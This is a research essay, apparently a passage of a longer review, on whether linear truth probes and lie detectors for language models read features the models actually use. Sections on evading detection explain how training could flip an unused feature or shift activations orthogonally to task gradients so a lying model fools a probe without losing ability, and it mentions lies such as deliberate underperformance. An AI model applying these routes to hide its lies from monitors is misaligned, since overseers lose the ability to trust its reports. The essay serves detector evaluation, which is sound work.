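The small model had to use truth because the researchers had removed every other clue. In ordinary text, the style of an encyclopaedia or a casual forum post may reveal how reliable the author is, so a model could get much of the same predictive benefit without checking any facts. Style probably isn't the whole explanation, since Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred between simple statements on unrelated topics, but nobody has measured how much truth improves prediction beyond what style already provides.

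Falsehoods in ordinary text are also less random than those in the experiment. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat will make predictable claims about horizons and space agencies. Knowing the theory is more useful for predicting that person's next sentence than knowing that the text is unreliable. "Truth" in the small model only means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so the experiment can't distinguish what is true from what most authors say.

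The experiments also test only the recall of separate facts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that real text has logical connections that their data lack, such as if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. A model that reasons through several steps might well need to track which intermediate claims are true, and the argument that models need their truth representations depends on something like this. But the benefit in these experiments comes from judging whether a text is reliable, which a model could do without using truth in its reasoning.

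## Do models use their truth representations to produce answers?

The second premise of the load-bearing argument is that a model's later computation uses its truth representation. Steering and ablation both test this. If adding a truth direction makes a model call a false statement true, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model might normally reach its answer by another route. If ablating the direction makes the answers worse, the model was probably relying on it. Ablation matters more to the load-bearing argument, which is about what a model loses when the representation is gone.

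### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark first used a method called patching to find which activations affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They showed the model two statements about cities, one labelled "TRUE" and the other "FALSE", and then asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They also ran a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the activations. Then they reran the false version many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the true version and measuring how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE".

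Three groups of activations had a clear effect. The first, at the city's name, probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The third directly encoded the label the model was about to give. The paper interprets the second group as holding the truth representation, because at that point the model has read the whole statement but has not started to answer.

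They then steered this second group. They took truth directions from probes trained on one topic, such as cities, and tested them on another, the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

To measure the effect, let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of steering false statements towards true is

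(*D* after steering − *D* before) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

Suppose *D* averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.4. The effect is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels genuinely true ones. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the logistic-regression direction and the second is for the difference-in-means direction:

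| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
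| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can therefore reverse much of the model's judgement about Spanish vocabulary. A direction learned from number comparisons, which a model presumably computes rather than recalls, can do the same. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to something shared by different kinds of true statement.

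Among the directions trained on true and false statements, difference in means had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The gap was very wide in the smaller model, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. It was much narrower in the larger model, where both exceptions occurred. Adding "smaller than" to the training data also made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the smaller model it cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. A probe can therefore detect truth more accurately while its direction influences the model's answers less.

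The directions in the last row, learned from likely and unlikely text, complicate the result. As probes, they did worse than chance on negated statements, but the difference-in-means version moved false statements towards "TRUE" about as well as the direction learned from cities. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they point out that true Spanish translations are also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Steering towards "likely" may therefore look like steering towards "true". In the larger model, the likelihood directions were less effective at steering from true to false, with effects of at most 0.46, compared with at least 0.89 for the truth directions. Repeating the test on negated statements, which are often true but improbable, would better separate the effects of truth and likelihood.

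### Removing the directions behind a yes or no

Marks and Tegmark added and subtracted directions but did not ablate them. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, added, subtracted and ablated directions in five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. The models answered almost all of them correctly before any intervention.

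Instead of fitting a probe, the researchers used gradient descent to search for directions that met three conditions:

- Adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to a false statement.
- Ablating it makes the model answer "No" to a true statement.
- The intervention changes little in the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

They looked for sets of up to five such directions, all at right angles to one another. Each set defines a cone, which contains every combination of the directions with non-negative weights. For two directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, the cone includes 3*v*₁ + *v*₂ but not *v*₁ − *v*₂. If every direction in the cone affects the verdict, ablating a random one should flip the answers. The researchers sampled 64 combinations from each cone and ablated each one at every layer and token position. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong:

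| Directions in the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone was enough to flip almost every answer. Most of these directions differed from the one a difference-in-means probe would find. In Gemma 9B, only one direction in each cone overlapped with the probe's direction, and only weakly, with a cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.23 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

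The directions might represent the answer instead of truth, which would weaken what looks like strong evidence that the models rely on truth directions. Every true statement in the experiment called for "Yes" and every false one for "No", so a direction that encoded only whether the model was about to say "Yes" would meet the first two conditions. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish truth from the answer, because a true statement would then call for "No". This objection applies less to the directions that Marks and Tegmark used, because those came from plain statements with no question attached.

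The switching rate has a related weakness. It covers only true statements, so a model that answered "No" to everything after ablation would score 100%. If ablation only removed a model's information about truth, the model should guess, unless it has a strong default answer. A switching rate of 100% suggests that ablation pushed the models towards "No", perhaps by removing whatever had been pushing them towards "Yes".

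Some evidence suggests that the directions represent more than a particular word. The researchers normally allowed only "Yes" and "No" as outputs, but when they lifted this restriction, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. The search also doesn't succeed for every concept, since Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. But agreement and disagreement are also the same in every language, so neither result rules out that the directions represent the answer.

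### Switching off individual neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that represent truth. A neuron here is one entry in the output of a model's attention or feed-forward parts. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to make models repeat misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order.

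For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much its activation contributed to the probability of each answer. They multiplied the change in the neuron's activation from a baseline by the average slope of the answer's probability along the way. For example, suppose a neuron's activation rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, and each unit of activation raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.05 and lowers that of the incorrect answer by 0.03. The neuron's contributions are then 0.10 and −0.06, a difference of 0.16 in favour of the correct answer.

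They kept neurons whose contribution was among the largest on at least 40% of the questions and reliably favoured the correct answer. To avoid chance patterns, they selected neurons using half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half. Then they set the selected neurons to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random neurons.

They also tested whether the effect carried over to TriviaQA, which asks general trivia questions, and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The first three results columns show accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the last two show the change in percentage points on the other tests:

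| Model | Neurons | Normal accuracy (%) | Random neurons off (%) | Truth neurons off (%) | TriviaQA change | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
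| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Switching off the truth neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer on TruthfulQA by an average of 22.1% of its original value. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy also fell on most of the other tests, so the truth neurons affect answers to questions beyond those the researchers used to find them.

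The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the researchers partly chose it. They started with the same threshold for selecting neurons in every model, then adjusted it until switching off those neurons made a noticeable difference without destroying the model's ability to follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25% of the largest value. The 22.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the models depend on truth in general.

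Random neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons have little influence on any given answer. A stronger control would switch off neurons that affect the model's answers just as much but don't favour correct ones. Li and colleagues used the random control only on TruthfulQA, so it gives no baseline for the losses on the other two tests.

Those losses vary widely by model and test. OLMo-2-7B fell to 28.1% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but lost almost nothing on TriviaQA. Mistral-Nemo showed the opposite pattern. If the neurons represented truth in general, accuracy should fall on both tests, since both measure knowledge. Some of the neurons may instead help the model choose among lettered options. MMLU has four options per question, while the other tests have two. OLMo-2-7B also started barely above the 50% guessing rate on TruthfulQA, so it had little accuracy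 to lose there.

### What later layers do to the truth direction

If later computation needs a truth direction, one might expect later layers to preserve it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested whether later layers do so in 14 models, each with fewer than four billion parameters. It measured how well a direction separates true from false statements, but not whether the models use that direction to answer questions.

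The method compares pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." It takes each activation at the full stop, which is the same in both sentences, so any difference must come from what the model computed earlier. The truth direction is the main direction along which the pairs differ.

Truth was usually easiest to read around the middle of the network, then became harder to read. To find out why, Vicidomini switched off either the feed-forward parts or the attention parts of the three layers after the peak. These are the AUROCs for four of the nine models in this test, with a new direction fitted in each condition:

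| Model | Before the three layers | After, without attention | After, normally | After, without feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.536 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.531 | 0.551 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.593 | 0.740 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.738 | 0.793 | 0.846 |

In all nine models, truth was easier to read when the feed-forward parts were off. Attention mostly helped to keep it readable.

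This could mean that the feed-forward parts erase information about truth, or that they add other information that makes it harder to find. A narrower experiment on six models removed only the part of a layer's feed-forward output along the truth direction. This improved the AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. But the average improvement was only 0.014, so direct erasure explains little of the decline.

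In the three models where the feed-forward output turned most sharply against the truth direction, keeping only the part of the output along that direction made truth harder to read in later layers, by 0.021 to 0.033. Those layers must have been using some of the removed output to rebuild the signal. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction is a "moving statistical summary" of where true and false statements differ, and that it changes from layer to layer.

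The decline doesn't refute the second premise, because a model can depend on a truth direction in some layers and discard it in others. The sentences end with a full stop and no question follows, so the model may have no further use for the truth signal. When a question does follow, a later layer can use the signal to produce an answer, after which the signal can fade. In the patching experiment, for example, influence over the answer moved from the end of the statement to the activations that encode the answer.

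The directions in Yu and colleagues' cones flipped the most answers when they came from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. Vicidomini's study included two of the same models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT, and found that truth was easiest to read just before the halfway point. The comparison is rough because only Yu and colleagues' prompts asked for a verdict, but it fits the possibility that their directions are closer to the model's answer than to its initial judgement of truth.

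### Judging a statement and reasoning with a fact

In most of these experiments, a model judges statements or chooses between answers. To judge whether a statement is true, a model probably has to represent the verdict somewhere. But the argument that models need their truth representations implies that hiding them would also degrade reasoning more widely, and a model might not use the feature behind its "true or false?" answers when it plans, does mathematics or writes code.

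The difference is easiest to see with the same fact in different tasks:

| Task | What the model needs | Does it need to judge a statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether Chicago is in Canada | Whether the claim matches what it knows | Yes |
| Say whether a trip from Chicago to Toronto crosses a border | The country of each city | No |
| Continue a text that places Chicago in Canada | How reliable the text is | It would help |
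| Check the line "17 × 6 = 112" in its own working | Whether the line is correct | Yes |

The model can answer the question about the border by recalling that Chicago is in the United States and Toronto is in Canada, without having to label a statement about either city as true. Recall worked without such a label in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer before a linear encoding of truth developed.

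This matters for lie detection because a detector typically reads the model's internal judgment of whether a sentence it has just produced is true. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that Chicago is in Canada. The detector checks for a sign that the model judges this sentence false, but planning a trip to Chicago later may depend only on the model's knowledge of where the city is. Training could change the judgment without changing that knowledge. The model would then get worse at judging its own statements but could still plan the trip correctly.

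### Is there evidence from outside true-or-false questions?

Yu and colleagues checked whether their interventions affected other tasks. They chose 200 prompts unlikely to involve disputed facts, including requests for summaries, rewriting and mathematics, and compared each model's output before and after ablation. They measured the change using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The mean divergence ranged from 0.026 to 0.045 across the four models for which they report it. For comparison, changing the odds between two possible words from 50–50 to 64–36 gives a divergence of about 0.04.

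The side effects were small partly because the method was designed to keep them small. The search penalised changes to unrelated output, and the researchers discarded any cone containing a direction with a divergence above 0.1. The result therefore doesn't show that removing a typical truth direction would be harmless.

It does show that some directions control yes-or-no answers and have little effect on other text. That is a problem for the argument that hiding truth representations must degrade reasoning, because training a model to evade a detector would also favour changes with few side effects. The comparison isn't exact, since ablating these directions made the models answer wrongly, while a model hiding a lie would need to keep the information about what is true somewhere.

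A small average divergence also doesn't show that reasoning was unharmed. One wrong digit can ruin a calculation while barely changing the average over all tokens. The search measured side effects over only 30 tokens of each response, too few for most multi-step solutions. Checking the final answers to mathematics or programming problems would be a much better test.

Ravfogel and colleagues steered LLaMA3-8B while it was only continuing a text, so their results are some evidence that models use their truth representations even when they aren't asked whether something is true. But the results show that these representations affect how much the model relies on its memory in a given context, not that it uses them to reason through a problem.

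Better evidence that models use their truth representations may come from self-checking. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may check a result and try again if it finds a mistake. Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that a reasoning model uses to check its answers. If a model's next step depends on such a check, a representation of correctness is part of its reasoning. Damaging that representation could make the model accept wrong results or keep searching after it has found the right one.

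The representation a model uses to check its own result may not be the one that a lie detector reads. A model solving a number puzzle can compare its result with a target, which doesn't require the same features as judging whether Paris is in France. To test whether self-checking and lie detection rely on the same representation, researchers could ablate a truth direction learned from ordinary statements and see whether the model can still detect its own mistakes.

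It isn't clear that models represent the truth of stored facts and the truth of calculations along the same direction. Directions learned from Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons changed verdicts on Spanish words, which suggests some overlap, but comparing two numbers is much simpler than a long calculation. Vicidomini's statements all concern stored facts, and the study proposes testing arithmetic next, with pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4". A shared direction would make it more plausible that a detector trained on facts also picks up something the model uses in mathematics, but showing that the model uses it would require an intervention.

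The most direct test would steer the model's representation of a statement's truth during a longer task. For example, researchers could tell a model that the bridge on Mill Lane is open, push the activations at the end of that sentence towards "false", and then ask for a route across the river. To check that the model wasn't just confused, they would also need to try random directions of the same size and directions that track how likely text is. If the model chose a different bridge, its planning would depend on the truth direction. If it still chose the Mill Lane bridge but answered "No" when asked whether that bridge was open, the direction would affect its true-or-false judgments but not its planning.

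## Does a lie detector read the features that the model uses?

The third premise is that a lie detector reads the same truth representation that the model uses. Researchers usually pick a detector because it separates lies from honest answers in their test data. Many patterns in the activations could separate the two, including some that don't affect what the model does next.

### How an unused feature can track truth

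A hypothetical model has activations with two entries. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers read it. The second is +3 or −3 on the same basis, but it is a by-product of the way the model recalls facts, and no later layer reads it. Changing the second entry therefore doesn't change the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't require removing it.

A difference-in-means probe on this model has the direction (2, 6). A false statement at (−1, −3) scores −20, and −18 of that comes from the second entry, the by-product. If training against the detector flips only that entry, the statement moves to (−1, 3) and scores +16, so the detector classifies it as true. The later layers still read −1 from the first entry, so the model reasons as well as before.

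Real networks keep information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with the task because it never varied. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy was hardly higher on networks trained on a mixture of tenses.

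Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When networks trained on the full data started from random word vectors instead, their accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A language model might similarly keep features from pretraining during post-training, even after they stop being useful.

### What control tasks and amnesic probing showed

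Researchers first worried that a probe might learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

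| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 |

The neural network's 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the network did nearly as well on random tags. The linear probe's result is more informative. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a poor comparison, because the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, which isn't true of real language.

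Memorisation is a smaller worry for lie detectors, because most are linear and researchers test them on statements that weren't in the training data, often on new topics. But a control task can't reveal the by-product in the invented model, because that entry really is in the activations and a probe can find it without memorising anything.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They studied BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for the property on the activations just before BERT's word-prediction layer, removed the probe's direction from those activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control,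 they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy of the most common label (%) | Words predicted normally (%) | Words predicted without the property (%) | Words predicted without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
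| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT lost much of its ability to predict words when researchers removed its information about parts of speech. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not reduce that ability, although probes could read those boundaries well. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

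Two details limit what this result implies about truth features. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case they were unused only by the end. And when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So a model can use a feature in one task but not in another. A truth feature that has no effect while a model writes a lie might still matter when the model later acts on the facts.

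Early work on truth probes found signs of a similar gap. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. On other questions the two were much closer. Averaging the probe's answers with the model's beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so each must have had information that the other lacked. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to different routes to an answer and to the probes' better-calibrated confidence. They found few cases that looked like deception.

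The comparison favoured the probes, which had trained on many examples, while the models answered without any. After GPT-2 XL was also trained on question-and-answer pairs, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets. Training can therefore close the gap between what a probe can read and the model's answers, perhaps because the model starts to use information it had not been using.

### What do current detectors pick up?

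A detector trained on honest and dishonest instructions can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* happened to test this when it asked Google's Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. When told to answer falsely, the models still gave the correct answer 29% to 41% of the time. A detector that responds to false answers should not have flagged these as lies.

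| Model size | AUROC when the model gave a false answer | AUROC when it gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe's output was the same whether or not the model had carried out the deception. The paper says the probe may have detected an intention to deceive, which a model could have without acting on it, but more likely detected the kind of prompt the model was given.

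A probe that detects instructions to lie may read a feature the model uses, since a model has to represent an instruction to follow it. But hiding that feature might only make the model worse at following instructions to lie. The probe would also detect little when a model lies without being told to.

The same study asked the models to answer in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. On the largest model, the probe's average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.485, which is about chance. A new probe, with four styles added to its training data, averaged 0.983 on four others. The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the drop, but the choice of layer seems to have mattered more. The new probe read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 even a probe trained without the extra data averaged about 0.92. Two probes that scored nearly perfectly on the original test had evidently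 found signals of very different quality.

Some probes reverse in new settings. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.147 on cases where pressure had led the model to contradict its own earlier answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads a record of lying that the model relies on, since such a record should have the same meaning in later layers from one conversation to the next. However, a model could still use a signal that reverses. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction reverses with negation, and later layers could use it if they also track whether the sentence is negated.

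Lie detectors also commonly reverse, scoring lies as more honest than true statements. In July 2026 two research organisations, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, ran a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest, in which 19 teams tried to catch lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an AI research group that competed, later tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset and significantly worse than chance on at least one other. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that the probes find real signals of lying in particular settings, and that the role of those signals changes with the context.

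The organisers' own baselines were no more consistent. Three probe methods averaged AUROCs of 0.565, 0.632 and 0.644 on the contest's validation data, against 0.758 for a smaller language model that only read the conversation. On the same set of questions, one of the probes scored 0.989 on Qwen 3.5 and 0.479 on Nemotron 3 Super. But the smaller model's lead came from the easier of two datasets, and on the harder one it was also close to chance.

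EleutherAI's best text-only method raised the average to 0.926, and adding signals from inside the models raised it only to 0.945. Most of the contest's lies were about facts that a judge could check, which favours text-based methods. Even so, the text-only result matters for the third premise because the method scored so well with no access to the activations. A high score is therefore weak evidence about which internal feature a detector reads, or whether it needs one at all.

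EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same sentence denying any knowledge of the answer. Because the replies were identical, their wording could not reveal which denials were false. Judges that read only the text still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate which questions the Gemma model could answer. A probe could similarly detect how obscure a question is instead of whether the model is hiding its answer.

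A more flexible detector may not avoid these shortcuts. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge their own transcripts by answering "did you lie?" The transcripts covered sycophancy, deliberate underperformance, false statements of fact and other types of lie, though some of these may not count as lying. The researchers trained on half of the types and held out the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

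These detectors are not probes, so the result is only indirect evidence about the third premise, and the researchers note that methods based on internal representations might do better. Still, fine-tuning can use anything the model computes while it reads a transcript, including information that no linear probe could extract. If the model had one general signal of having lied, the detectors could have learned to use it. They seem instead to have learned the surface form of each setting. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another kind, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

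In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produces the justification may have no information about why the model chose the option. If so, the model has no record of the lie for a detector to read.

### Choosing a detector for its effect on the model

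Researchers selected all of these detectors for accuracy. Defenders of the load-bearing argument can reply that researchers should also select for causal effect, keeping only detectors whose directions affect what the model does. Difference-in-means directions already have an advantage by that standard.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to separate the features a lie detector reads from those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction in the model still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

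To see which parts of the direction matter, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction *d*ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ, and only a few of them active at once. The probe's score then splits into one term per feature:

*w·a* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w·d*ᵢ)

Here *w·d*ᵢ measures how well feature *i* lines up with the probe. The researchers also ranked the features by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in each one. Of the 200 features best aligned with the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the answer was most sensitive. Then they removed small sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

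| What they removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 | not reported |
| 16 features contributing most to the score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The second row supports the load-bearing argument. The features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting both their strength and their alignment, also have the largest effect on the answers, so this probe is reading features that the model uses.

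The other rows are less reassuring. The features best aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the features that ranked high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. Alignment matters because training that lets gradients pass through the detector pushes hardest on the best-aligned features. In this model, those features affected the answers fairly little, so training could change them without changing the answers much.

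The experiment covers one model and one layer, and changed answers don't necessarily show that the model lost an ability. Before the researchers removed the features high in both rankings, the model answered "True" to 89% of the statements in one sample of 800. Removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The features may therefore partly encode a general push towards "True", much like the push towards "Yes" that could explain Yu and colleagues' results.

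Other directions seem to have no effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that reads the truth perfectly from a model that answers rivals falsely. Steering along the probe's direction at four strengths produced no truthful answers to rivals in 1,000 trials at each strength. The test can't show whether the model ignores the feature or uses it to lie, because changing the feature wouldn't make the model honest in either case.

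### Testing a detector by removing its direction

If a detector reads what the model needs, removing the detector's own direction should make the model worse at tasks that depend on the truth. A direct test would go like this:

1. Choose the detector and fix its direction *w* before measuring any effect on ability.
2. Ablate *w* at every layer and token position, so that later layers can't write it back.
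3. Measure the model's final answers on tasks that need facts, such as planning a route or finding the mistake in a calculation, and on tasks that don't, such as rewording a sentence.
4. Repeat everything with random directions in place of *w*.

Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing *w*. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. A fair control is a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along *w*. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses 100 random directions for its steering tests, plus ten that encode irrelevant differences between words. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give in when a user disputes a correct answer, also uses as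 a control a direction that had failed an earlier validation check. If removing even that direction changed the behaviour, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some general way.

Researchers should also count how many answers an ablation corrects, not just how many it changes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, ablating a random direction changed 7 of 25 false answers and corrected none. Ablating the direction of the false word the model had given corrected 11.

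Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction cannot show whether a model needs a piece of information, because the information usually remains elsewhere. Suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can recover *y* perfectly. If later layers read the second copy, removing the first has no effect, even though the model depends on *y*.

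Jiang found this in small sequence models that track quantities such as the number of open brackets. After every ablation, new probes were as accurate as the original ones. In one pretrained model, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing every direction from which a linear probe could read the quantity eliminated almost all of that accuracy.

The third premise concerns only what one detector reads, so this objection is less serious here than it would be if the question were whether the model needs the truth. A model that works just as well without *w* doesn't need *w* and can change it without getting worse, even if it needs the truth in some other form. A null result would therefore still count against the detector.

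A positive result is harder to interpret, as the invented model with the by-product shows. Its false statements are at (−1, −3) and its true ones at (1, 3), both along the detector's direction (2, 6). Ablating that direction moves them all to (0, 0), which erases the entry that the later layers use. Ablation would therefore cause a large loss and the detector would pass the test, although the model can evade the detector without that loss by flipping the other entry.

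A better test would also look for ways to move the score without hurting performance. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient of the model's performance on task *j* with respect to the activation. A small change *δ* with *g*ⱼ·*δ* = 0 for every task leaves performance about the same, and it fools the detector if it also lowers the suspicion score. Such a change exists unless *w* is a weighted sum of the *g*ⱼ. In the invented model, the only gradient points along (1, 0) and *w* is (2, 6), so changing only the second entry works. With thousands of dimensions and a handful of tasks, *w* would almost never be an exact weighted sum of the gradients. Cases can still differ in how far the score moves before performance suffers, and in whether training can produce the change.

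Nobody seems to have published the full ablation test on a lie detector. Tiwari and colleagues come closest. They removed a truth probe's whole direction from a running model, but they did so at a single layer, used random features instead of random directions as the control, and counted changed answers to true-or-false questions. Nobody seems to have reported even a partial test like this for the probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions, where a loss of factual ability would be more surprising.

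## Could a model keep the truth in a form the detector misses?

Even if a detector reads a representation that the model uses, the load-bearing argument still needs its fourth and fifth premises. These are that a lying model can evade the detector only by altering that representation, and that no equally good substitute is easily available. Either premise may be false if the model can keep the same information about truth in another form, or already holds it elsewhere. Simple mathematics shows whether this is possible, and experiments on ordinary models give some idea of how likely it is.

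### How much information about truth must a model hold?

A model that acts on the truth must contain information about it. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity disappear when we learn another. Let *T* be whether a statement is true, *S* the model's internal state and *A* its answer. If the answer depends on the truth only through the state, the data processing inequality says that

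*I*(*T*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

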